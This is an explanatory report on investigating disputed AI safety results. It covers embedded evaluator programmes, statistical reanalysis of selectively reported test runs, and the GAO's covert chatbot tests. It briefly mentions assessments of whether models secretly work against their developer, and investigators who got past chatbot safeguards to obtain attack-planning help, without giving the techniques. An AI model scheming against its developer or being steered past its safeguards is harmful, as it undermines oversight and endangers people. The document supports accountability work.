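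Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme sound somewhat more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners. But it describes the daily work fairly, and evaluators already on site could notice a problem before anyone makes an allegation.

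Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material remain off limits. If Anthropic asked its lawyers to investigate a dispute, privilege would probably prevent METR from reading their interview notes.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" and linking the programme to the White House accord. The four organisations have quite different jobs:

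- Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) to date. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor models, depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will review the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
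- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The published terms for Apollo are the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and can see code, training data and intermediate model versions, but only for the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove supporting evidence from the reports, but Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

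The limits on contact with staff are the most restrictive. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An employee who wanted to report a falsified test would therefore have to let OpenAI know they were talking to Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

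Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from a conversation unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The restriction protects readers from rumours and casual mistakes, but in a dispute the most valuable witness may be an employee whose account the company denies. Investigators would need to be able to publish that account as a disputed claim, with the company's response.

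Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fell well short of this. thezvi also noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The Midas Project disputed whether OpenAI had done so with GPT-5.3-Codex. The three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October also objected that the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. Transluce may come closer to examining compliance in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results inform release decisions.

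### The companies' reasons for limits

Anthropic mainly argues that some safety information would help attackers and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents deep access for a few evaluators as an alternative to publishing everything. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

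Developers have good reason to protect their secrets, but an investigation may need to examine those same secrets. One of Reuters' sources said companies and evaluators often disagree because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. Designs that make a model harder to monitor are an example.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets during an investigation by using monitored computers, working on the company's premises and splitting sensitive material between team members. Companies already take similar precautions during mergers, when a small "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. These precautions address most concerns about leaks of designs and data. Confidentiality is a weaker justification for OpenAI's limits on conversations with staff,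 because assessors whom the company trusts with source code and training data could also be trusted to keep a conversation confidential.

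## Reanalysing the disputed data

Reanalysis means recomputing a disputed result from the original records and testing how much it depends on the developer's choices. A re-run repeats the test on the same version of the model to get new data. Investigators use reanalysis to learn whether the developer reported its results accurately, and a re-run to learn whether those results were typical of the model.

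### The procedure

Before opening any results, the investigators should write down how they will calculate the disputed figure and give a dated copy to the convening body. Otherwise they could try several methods and keep the one that suits them, which may be exactly what the developer stands accused of. They can then work through six steps, using the records that the custodian froze at the start:

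1. List every run of the test, including discarded ones, with the date, model version and settings of each.
2. Match each published claim to its record. For every figure in the disputed part of the system card, the investigators find the run behind it and check that the version, settings and number of attempts are the ones the card describes.
3. Recompute the figure from the raw transcripts and grades. Ideally, two analysts write their own code and compare answers only at the end.
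4. Re-grade a random sample of the model's answers, using graders who do not know the original verdicts.
5. Vary the analysis choices, such as how to count refusals, and record how much the result moves.
6. Re-run the test on the same model version, often enough to measure how much its results vary.

A team may have a good reason to discard a run, for example if a tool failed to start or someone loaded the wrong prompts. The investigators should check whether staff recorded the reason before they saw the score, and whether they kept other runs with the same fault. If a team says it discarded three runs because of a network error but kept a fourth with the same error and a better score, the error probably wasn't the real reason.

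### The lowest of ten runs

A developer can badly mislead readers with a genuine result. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of the prompts in a safety test. The developer runs the test ten times, with 200 prompts each time, and gets 12, 8, 10, 5, 14, 9, 11, 7, 13 and 11 harmful answers. It publishes only the fourth run, with a rate of 2.5%. That figure matches the developer's log but is half the true rate.

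The developer in this example was not especially lucky. If the true rate is *p* and each run has *n* prompts, the results of single runs scatter around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or about 1.54 percentage points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations below the average. (The two values of 1.54 match by coincidence.) The expected published figure is therefore 5 − 1.54 × 1.54, or about 2.6%. An exact calculation, which allows for harmful answers coming in whole numbers, gives 2.8%.

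Suppose a later and much larger test puts the true rate at 5%. The chance that one run shows 2.5% or less is then about 6%, and the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is 1 − (1 − 0.062)¹⁰, or about 47%. A published figure of 2.5% or less is therefore nearly eight times as likely from a developer that picked the best of ten runs as from one that ran the test once. That is a reason for suspicion, but about one honest developer in 16 would get such a result by luck. Only the list of runs can show whether a developer selected its result, so it comes first in the procedure.

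The better remedy is to pool all ten runs, which together had 100 harmful answers out of 2,000, or 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 6%. Publishing a margin of error for the chosen run doesn't solve the problem, because the method assumes that nobody picked the run for its result, and most readers will remember the 2.5% anyway. The usual 95% interval for that run's 5 harmful answers out of 200 is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which happens to include the true rate.

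This interval treats the 2,000 answers as independent, but they aren't if the developer used the same 200 prompts in every run, because a prompt that causes one failure will often cause another. In that case, the pooled figure is still the best estimate for those 200 prompts, but the interval is too narrow for prompts in general. Investigators can correct the interval by resampling whole prompts, keeping all ten answers to each.

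A perfect score needs similar caution. If a model gives no harmful answers in *n* trials, the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. For 200 trials the answer is about 1.5%, so a model with no failures on the test could still give 15,000 harmful answers to a million similar prompts. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule is also weaker when a clean run has been selected from several. With a true rate of 1.5%, a single run of 200 trials is clean about 5% of the time, but the chance of getting at least one clean run out of ten is almost 40%.

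Picking the best of several results is sometimes right. If the ten runs tested ten different versions of a model, the developer should prefer the safest one. But part of that version's lead was probably luck, so its score will tend to overstate its safety. The developer should retest that version on fresh prompts and publish the second score.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a well-known public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. The scores measure what users like, not safety, but a company that can hide its worse results gains the same advantage on either kind of measure.

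Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. They sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and tried to identify the anonymous models. They traced ten private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested all 27 in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories, and suspect that only certain companies knew private testing was possible.

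The best evidence of how much a company can gain by choosing which score to publish comes from two experiments the researchers ran with their own models. In the first, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four rival models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company that could publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one would have gained four places by chance alone. In the second experiment, the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

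The advantage grows with the number of entries. The arithmetic from the ten-run example suggests that the best of 27 identical copies, with margins of this size, would score about 20 points too high. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, and Singh and colleagues could not see the versions' private scores, so they measured the opportunity for selection much better than its effect on Llama 4. Someone with Meta's records could calculate the effect directly.

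The paper comes mostly from researchers at Cohere, a company that competes on the ranking. They started the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. This is a reason to read their criticism of competitors with care, but it matters less for the experiment with identical copies, which the site could easily repeat. They mainly recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those from private tests. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its safety tests by registering each run with an outsider before it starts.

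### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

A safety figure can be wrong because of a miscalculation, even when nobody has hidden any data. In January 2017 NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, closed its investigation of a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The agency reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. These rates counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed. Tesla later cited this reduction in defence of Autopilot.

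Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, had to sue the US Department of Transportation to get the data. Its 2019 report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, traced the fall in the crash rate to missing mileage data. NHTSA needed each car's mileage before and after Autosteer was installed to compare the two rates, but only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete records of both. For many of the others, the agency had in effect counted unknown miles as zero while still counting the crashes.

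For example, a group of cars that had two crashes in two million miles before the installation had a rate of one per million. If half of those miles are missing from the records, the rate appears to be two per million, and a later rate of one per million looks like a 50% improvement even though the rate has not changed.

Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate *rose* by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had thrown out most of the cars. The remaining 13% may not be typical, so their higher crash rate doesn't show that Autosteer causes crashes. The reanalysis still overturned the 40% figure, which depended on mileage that nobody had. NHTSA also knew only whether a car had Autosteer installed, not whether the driver was using it at the time of the crash.

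AI developers could make the same mistake with usage figures. Suppose a company loses a week of its ordinary chat logs in March but keeps all of that month's reports of harmful answers. The calculated rate of harmful answers for March will be too high, and a filter introduced in April will seem to work better than it does. Investigators can catch this by counting how many records lack each value before they calculate anything.

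### Grading the answers again

To find grading mistakes, investigators have to re-grade a sample of the answers that passed as well as those that failed, since recomputing the score won't reveal them. Suppose a grading program marked 50 of 2,000 answers as harmful. Checking only those 50 could reveal false alarms but no missed harms. If the investigators also re-grade 200 of the other 1,950 answers and judge four of them to be harmful, the program probably missed about 39 in total (2% of 1,950). Assuming that the 50 were correct, the harmful-answer rate rises from 2.5% to about 4.5%. With only four missed answers in the sample, the true rate could easily be from about 3% to 7%, so the investigators would want to grade more answers before publishing a correction.

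At least two people should grade each answer separately. If they often disagree, the test's definition of harm is too vague to support a precise score, and the investigators should say so. Mixing in answers from other models also helps, because the graders then can't tell which answers matter to the case.

Medical researchers have used blind re-grading in a dispute with much higher stakes. The RECORD trial followed 4,447 patients to test rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. In 2009 the trial's researchers reported that 321 patients on rosiglitazone had died of cardiovascular disease or been hospitalised for it, compared with 323 on older drugs. But doctors in the trial knew which drug each patient was taking, and this could have influenced which events they reported. A reviewer at the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read a sample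 of the case files and concluded that staff had mishandled some cases, mostly in the drug's favour. The FDA then required the company to have outsiders judge the cases again.

The Duke Clinical Research Institute re-graded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and also tracked down some missing follow-up data. Mahaffey and colleagues published the results in 2013. They counted 181 patients on rosiglitazone who had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular or unknown causes, compared with 188 in the other group. There were slightly more heart attacks with rosiglitazone (68 against 60), but chance could easily explain the difference. The re-grade therefore confirmed the original result, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug later that year. GlaxoSmithKline paid for the work, although graders who don't know which patients took the company's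 drug have little opportunity to favour it. The more serious objection was that nobody can re-grade an event that a doctor never wrote down. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a conversation that the company failed to log.

A reanalysis of the original records from Study 329 overturned its published conclusion. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline, had given 275 adolescents with major depression a placebo, paroxetine or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. A 2001 article described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the trial using the plan the company had written before it had any results. Patients' scores on a standard depression scale improved by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 points with the placebo, a difference that was neither statistically significant nor large enough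 to matter to patients.

The reanalysis of harms was more alarming. Le Noury and colleagues found 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, while the 2001 article had counted five, under the heading "emotional lability". No calculation based on the article's categories would have revealed this, because that label did not show that patients had been suicidal or had injured themselves.

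Jureidini and colleagues had already explained in 2008 how an unsuccessful trial came to look successful. The original plan named eight measures of whether the drug worked, and paroxetine did not beat the placebo on any of them. The company's researchers tested at least 19 other measures, four of which favoured paroxetine, and the article emphasised those four. This is the same kind of selection as publishing the lowest of ten runs, except that the researchers were choosing among measures. An investigator who listed only the runs would miss selection among measures, so the list needs to include every way the team scored each run.

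Some of the people who reanalysed Study 329 had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits over antidepressants. They disclosed this, and their conclusion on effectiveness is easy to check because it follows the company's own plan. Their count of harms required more judgement. GlaxoSmithKline let them view about 77,000 pages of patient records through a remote connection, one page at a time, and they needed about 1,000 hours to examine a third of the files. They concentrated on patients who had left the trial early or suffered serious harm, which is a sensible way to look for missed cases but can't give a complete count. Investigators at an AI developer should make sure their access agreement lets them search the transcripts with software, since even a small test can produce more text than this.

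### Changing the analysis

Two honest analysts can get different results from the same records because they treat awkward cases differently. One may count a refusal as a safe answer, while the other leaves it out. If there are two ways of counting refusals, three of handling attempts that ran out of time and two defensible sets of prompts, there are 12 versions of the result. The investigators should calculate and publish all 12, because publishing only the least favourable would be selective reporting. If the developer's figure is somewhere in the middle, its choices did not skew the result. If it is the most favourable of the 12, the investigators should find out when the team chose its method and whether anyone had seen the scores by then.

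The reanalysis of the Six Cities study is the best model for this kind of work. Dockery and colleagues had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after allowing for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the study in 1997 when it set strict limits on fine particles in the air. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard instead asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The agency and motor vehicle makers both fund the institute, and they had opposite interests in the result.

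A team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa did the work in two stages and published it in 2000. In the first stage, it compared a random sample of questionnaires and death certificates with the computer files, then recalculated the main result. The team found a programming error that had ended some participants' follow-up too early. Correcting it raised the 26% to 28%.

In the second stage the team tried other statistical models and tested whether other differences between people, or between cities, could explain the deaths. They still found a link with pollution, but the effect seemed to be concentrated among people with no education beyond high school, which the original article had not reported. Krewski's team also reanalysed a larger study of about 150 cities and again confirmed the main finding, though sulphur dioxide seemed to account for part of the effect there. Because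 the Six Cities study had only six cities to compare, no reanalysis could rule out the possibility that something else that differed between them explained part of the link.

Reanalysis upheld Six Cities and RECORD but overturned Study 329 and the Autosteer claim. Harvard had asked for the Six Cities reanalysis and GlaxoSmithKline had paid for the RECORD one, while outside critics carried out the other two. Investigators may tend to please whoever invites them, or critics may choose weak claims to attack, and four cases are too few to tell which. A convening body can guard against either problem by asking both sides to propose analyses and finalising the list before anyone sees a result.

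### Running the test again

Besides the frozen model and its filters, a re-run needs the same type of account and the same hidden instructions from the developer to the model as the original test used. It can be hard to confirm that all of these match. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that a model on Chatbot Arena's public ranking was the version customers could use.

The re-run also has to be large enough. In the invented example, a single new run of 200 prompts would probably produce a figure near 5%, but the difference from the published 2.5% could easily be chance. The investigators would need a few thousand answers to be confident of the true rate. That would show them that the published figure was too low, but they would have to return to the list of runs to learn why.

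Investigators should add some fresh prompts of the same kind, because a developer may have trained the model on the originals, deliberately or not. Singh and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by training versions of a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A model trained this way would repeat its good score on the old prompts and do worse on the new ones.

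### The GAO chatbot tests

A dispute in November 2026 shows what happens when a company tests a newer model instead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, had secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring to see whether they would help plan a violent attack. GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, describes how each chatbot's safeguards responded, for example by refusing a request or removing information. Investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques, and within 12 hours each chatbot had supplied information that could help an attacker. GAO checked this information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It did not publish the prompts or reveal which chatbot produced which results.

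OpenAI responded by rerunning the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on GPT-6 Astra, its newer model. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but GAO's report did not independently verify this. An OpenAI spokesperson also said that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements (Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*).

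These improvements may be real, and they matter to anyone who uses ChatGPT today. But GAO's finding was about the version available in spring 2026, and Astra's answers are not evidence of what that version did. OpenAI's replay may not be a good test of Astra either. A person trying to get around a safeguard reads each refusal and tries something else, whereas the replay uses prompts written in response to a different model's answers. Astra might refuse all the old prompts and still comply with a person who spent 12 hours adapting to its answers.

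OpenAI's own review of the old responses is more informative. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that OpenAI found three responses that fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. By acknowledging those three, OpenAI accepted at least part of GAO's finding. If the three were among the 325, they amount to 0.9%. That is a low failure rate per response, but an attacker needs only a few useful answers and can ignore hundreds of refusals. Kevin Walsh of GAO made a similar point about a company he did not name. Its representatives had told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer suggestions. Walsh replied that "those safeguards didn't work", because GAO had still obtained the information it was after.

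OpenAI's stronger objection was that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. In response, GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. The second step of the procedure would resolve this. Someone with security clearance could check each line of the plans and mark whether the detail came from a transcript and, if so, whether the investigator had already supplied it in a prompt.

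Anthropic, the developer of Claude, complained that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had helped. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not show which chatbot was safest. With one scenario per chatbot, GAO could not estimate how often the safeguards fail, although one verified failure is enough to disprove a claim that they always hold.

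The companies also had trouble checking GAO's work. Anthropic wrote to GAO asking for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had good reason to keep its methods from the public, since other people could copy them, but it could still share them confidentially with the companies or with a government testing body such as CAISI. Two companies also removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake. Anyone who tests a chatbot covertly should therefore save a separate copy of each exchange as it happens.

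To find out how ChatGPT performed that spring, a neutral tester would need GAO's prompts and OpenAI's model from that period, with its original filters. The type of account also matters. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that it considers paid American accounts like the ones GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones. The tester could first replay the prompts many times to see how often the old model gave the same kind of answer. Several people could then attempt the scenario from the beginning, adapting to the model's refusals as GAO's investigators did, and blinded graders could score the results. If OpenAI has not kept that version, GAO's transcripts are the best remaining evidence of how the model behaved.

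## Reaching findings and publishing them

Once investigators have recomputed a disputed figure, they must decide whether the published data were wrong or misleading, and then whether anyone is to blame. They should answer these questions separately, because a system card with a false figure needs correcting even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

### Misconduct and honest error

Part 93, the American regulation on research misconduct, has definitions that help in judging blame. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Fabrication*, 2024). An AI developer would do this if it published a score for a test that nobody had run. Falsification covers manipulating equipment or processes, or "changing or omitting data or results" so that the record no longer represents the research accurately (Code of Federal Regulations, *Falsification*,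 2024). Selective reporting can therefore be falsification even if every published number is true. A team that ran a test ten times and published only the best run would probably meet the definition, unless it told readers about the other nine.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for findings of research misconduct* sets three conditions for a finding of misconduct, so a false or incomplete result is not enough by itself. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must show that the allegation is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence").

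Under Part 93, people act recklessly if they are indifferent to a known risk that the work contains fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. If an engineer warns a manager that a colleague may have deleted the failed runs from a safety test, and the manager approves the score without asking questions, that is probably reckless. If the warning never reached the manager, approving the score might be careless, but it would not be misconduct under Part 93. The regulation also excludes honest error and differences of opinion. California's SB 53 is stricter, because it excuses a false statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith.

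The condition about accepted practices is hard to apply to AI because developers have few agreed rules on what a system card must contain. A company that published its best run could answer that its competitors do the same. Investigators can partly avoid this problem by holding the company to its own description of its methods. If a card presents a score as the average of all runs but the company left out three, the company departed from its stated method, whatever its competitors do.

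### How strong the evidence must be

Under the preponderance standard, an unlikely charge needs stronger evidence than a likely one. Suppose that someone hid one in every ten missing results and the rest are missing by mistake. The odds of concealment start at 1 to 9. Investigators then find a message that is five times as likely to exist if someone hid the result as if it went missing by mistake. The odds become 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36%, which is below the 50% the charge must exceed, so it fails. A message that was 20 times as likely would raise the odds to 20 to 9, or about 69%, and the charge would succeed.

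There is also an argument for raising the standard of proof itself when the charge is grave, because a mistaken finding of fraud can end a career, whereas a mistaken finding of carelessness usually does less harm. Some American courts accordingly require "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than preponderance, before they find that someone committed fraud. But a higher standard makes it easier to clear guilty people. A convening body that wants a higher standard should write it into the terms of reference before anyone has seen the evidence, and apply it only to accusations of dishonesty. The ordinary standard is enough for deciding whether a published score was wrong, since correcting a score doesn't accuse anyone.

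### Bell Labs and Jan Hendrik Schön

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent, faced both questions in 2002. For about two years, physicists had admired results from the lab in which organic materials appeared to work as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other groups could not reproduce the results. That spring, physicists inside and outside the company noticed that graphs in different papers looked suspiciously alike. Jan Hendrik Schön was the only author common to all the papers.

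In late May, Bell Labs appointed a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. Two other members, Supriyo Datta and Herbert Kroemer, were also from universities. The remaining two had closer ties to Bell Labs. Herwig Kogelnik worked there, and Donald Monroe worked at a company that its parent, Lucent, had spun off, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*.

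*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) describes how the committee first worked out exactly what the allegations were. By 20 June it had complaints about 25 papers with 20 co-authors, and it picked 24 allegations to examine in detail. Some were that Schön had presented the same data as measurements of different materials or devices, and others were that his results were too precise for a real experiment or contradicted known physics. The committee sent questionnaires to all the co-authors and interviewed Schön and his three main collaborators.

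Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory, and no working devices remained to test. The committee instead used numbers embedded in electronic drafts of the papers. In a paper reporting superconductivity in a plastic called polythiophene, it found that two curves presented as separate measurements were identical except at a single point, once one was multiplied by 3.96. Another paper claimed a precision that would have required 5,000 measurements. Schön admitted that he had replaced some real data with a calculated curve, and told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better." If an AI developer had lost its logs, investigators could learn just as much from drafts of its system card.

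Beasley's committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. It found six others troubling but saw no compelling evidence of misconduct in them, and it decided that the remaining two had no clear relationship to publications. Schön said that his substitutions of whole data sets could have been honest mistakes, but the committee thought their number showed, at a minimum, "reckless disregard" for the data. It was harsher about the polythiophene curves, which it said could not possibly be real.

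The committee did not decide whether Schön's discoveries were real because, it said, nobody could directly confirm or refute them without the raw data or the devices. Schön conceded "various mistakes" but maintained that he had observed the effects and had never wanted to mislead anyone. His statement appears in an appendix to the report, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Bell physicist found responsible for misconduct in nano research* (2002).

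The committee found no misconduct by any of Schön's 20 co-authors. Schön had done nearly all the measurements alone, and no colleague had witnessed the most important results. The committee then considered whether the co-authors had done enough to check work that carried their names. It found no widely accepted standard for this, so it adopted a few working principles and took account of each person's expertise, seniority and part in the research. It concluded that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities, but it left open the case of Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author. Physics Today reports that the committee had concentrated on him. He had acted properly once people raised concerns, but the committee questioned whether he should have demanded more checks of such extraordinary results. Executives who approve a system card without seeing any logs are in much the same position,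 and an investigation's remit could include what they did to check that the card was accurate.

Bell Labs had promised to publish the report, and released all 127 pages on 25 September, about four months after appointing the committee. The company dismissed Schön immediately. The inquiry is a good model for reaching findings, because the committee examined the allegations one by one and admitted what it could not establish. The inquiry was weaker on the company's role. Managers had heard of problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness, but the committee's remit covered only the papers. The finding that Schön had acted alone suited Bell Labs, although the committee had good evidence for it.

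### The World Bank's Doing Business report

Blame is harder to assign when the accused gave or approved instructions and other people changed the data. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In December 2020, after finding irregularities, the Bank corrected several rankings, moving China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. The following month the Bank hired WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI, to find out how the improper changes happened.

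WilmerHale concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva (AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021)). By then, Georgieva was running the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Devex's *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal* quotes two details of her role. She approved score changes that "could be justified in light of differing expert opinions", and just before the Doing Business report went to press she visited a manager's home to collect a copy, "presumably to make sure the changes to China's data were sufficient".

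The Bank's board authorised the release of WilmerHale's report in September 2021, and the World Bank (2021) announced the same day that it would discontinue *Doing Business*. Georgieva said in a statement from the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. Her lawyer later complained that WilmerHale had not given her a proper chance to answer the accusations. WilmerHale said it had followed the Bank's rules.

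The IMF's executive board reviewed the matter and announced on 11 October that the information before it did not conclusively show that Georgieva had played an improper role. It expressed full confidence in her, and she kept her job.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A charge can be more likely true than not and still fall short of conclusive proof, so WilmerHale and the IMF's board might have agreed on the probability. WilmerHale's task was to explain to the Bank what had gone wrong there, while the board had to decide whether to keep the IMF's managing director. Replacing her would have been disruptive, which gave the board a reason to demand strong proof.

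The dispute was also mostly about motive. The word "presumably" marks WilmerHale's explanation of the home visit as an inference. A report should separate such inferences from events supported by a record or witness, so that readers can accept one without accepting the other.

Changes that experts could justify are a particular problem for investigators. If a manager asks staff to look for defensible ways to raise a ranking, each change may survive scrutiny on its own, but the final ranking will still be biased. The same could happen with the choices behind a safety score. Investigators can ask whether anyone looked equally hard for defensible changes that would have made the result worse.

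### Choosing a verdict

Investigators need more verdicts than guilty and not guilty. Earlier disputes provide examples of most of them.

| Verdict | What the investigators found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The records support the statement, and nothing important is missing | The heart results of the RECORD diabetes trial, after blind re-grading |
| Honest error | The figure was wrong, but nobody knew or ignored a warning | The programming error in the Six Cities pollution study |
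| Misleading but not dishonest | Readers would get the wrong idea, but the evidence does not show an intention to deceive | The Climatic Research Unit's 1999 graph |
| Difference of opinion | The parties agree on the facts and both readings are reasonable | Possibly the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute |
| Reckless | Someone ignored a known risk that the data were false | At a minimum, Schön's repeated substitution of whole data sets |
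| Deliberate | Someone knowingly invented, changed or hid data | Schön's use of calculated curves as measurements |
| Not proven | The evidence points to misconduct but is too weak | The six "troubling" allegations against Schön |
| Cannot be determined | The necessary evidence is missing or out of reach | Whether Schön's discoveries were real |

Readers can easily mistake the last two verdicts for a clean result. If a developer has deleted the model and its logs, investigators should state that nobody can now check the published score and explain who deleted them and when, not merely report that they found no evidence against the score.

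Investigators may need to reach several verdicts on one dispute. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, they might decide that OpenAI's reading of its framework was an honest difference of opinion, that the system card was still misleading about the model's autonomy, and that nobody can determine how autonomous the model was. A single overall verdict would hide at least one of these findings.

### Replies and redactions

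Before publication, people whom a report may criticise should see the relevant passages and the evidence behind them, and have a chance to reply. This protects them and also catches mistakes, since an engineer may know that a strange log entry has a harmless explanation. The complainant should have the same chance to correct the passages on the allegation. Investigators can print the replies in an appendix, as Beasley's committee did, and keep the earlier draft so that the convening body can see what changed after the company read it.

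*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed publication rules for AI. The rules are for evaluators who work inside a developer, but most of them also suit an investigation. Evaluators share the report with the developer, which has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. The evaluators keep editorial control, state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions, and can publish any remaining disagreements.

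Following a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a developer could redact four kinds of material: information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. The developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Two of these categories need tighter wording in a dispute over safety data. A bad test result is commercially sensitive in that it could drive customers away, so the agreement should limit that category to things like model designs and training methods. Legal privilege could cover most of what employees told the company's lawyers, but investigators can reduce that problem by interviewing the employees themselves.

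A report should describe its redactions specifically. METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack gives a general assurance about them. Investigators could go further by marking each gap in the text, naming the category of material removed, and listing any finding that readers can no longer check. An unredacted copy should go to the convening body, or to a regulator if the company appointed the investigators.

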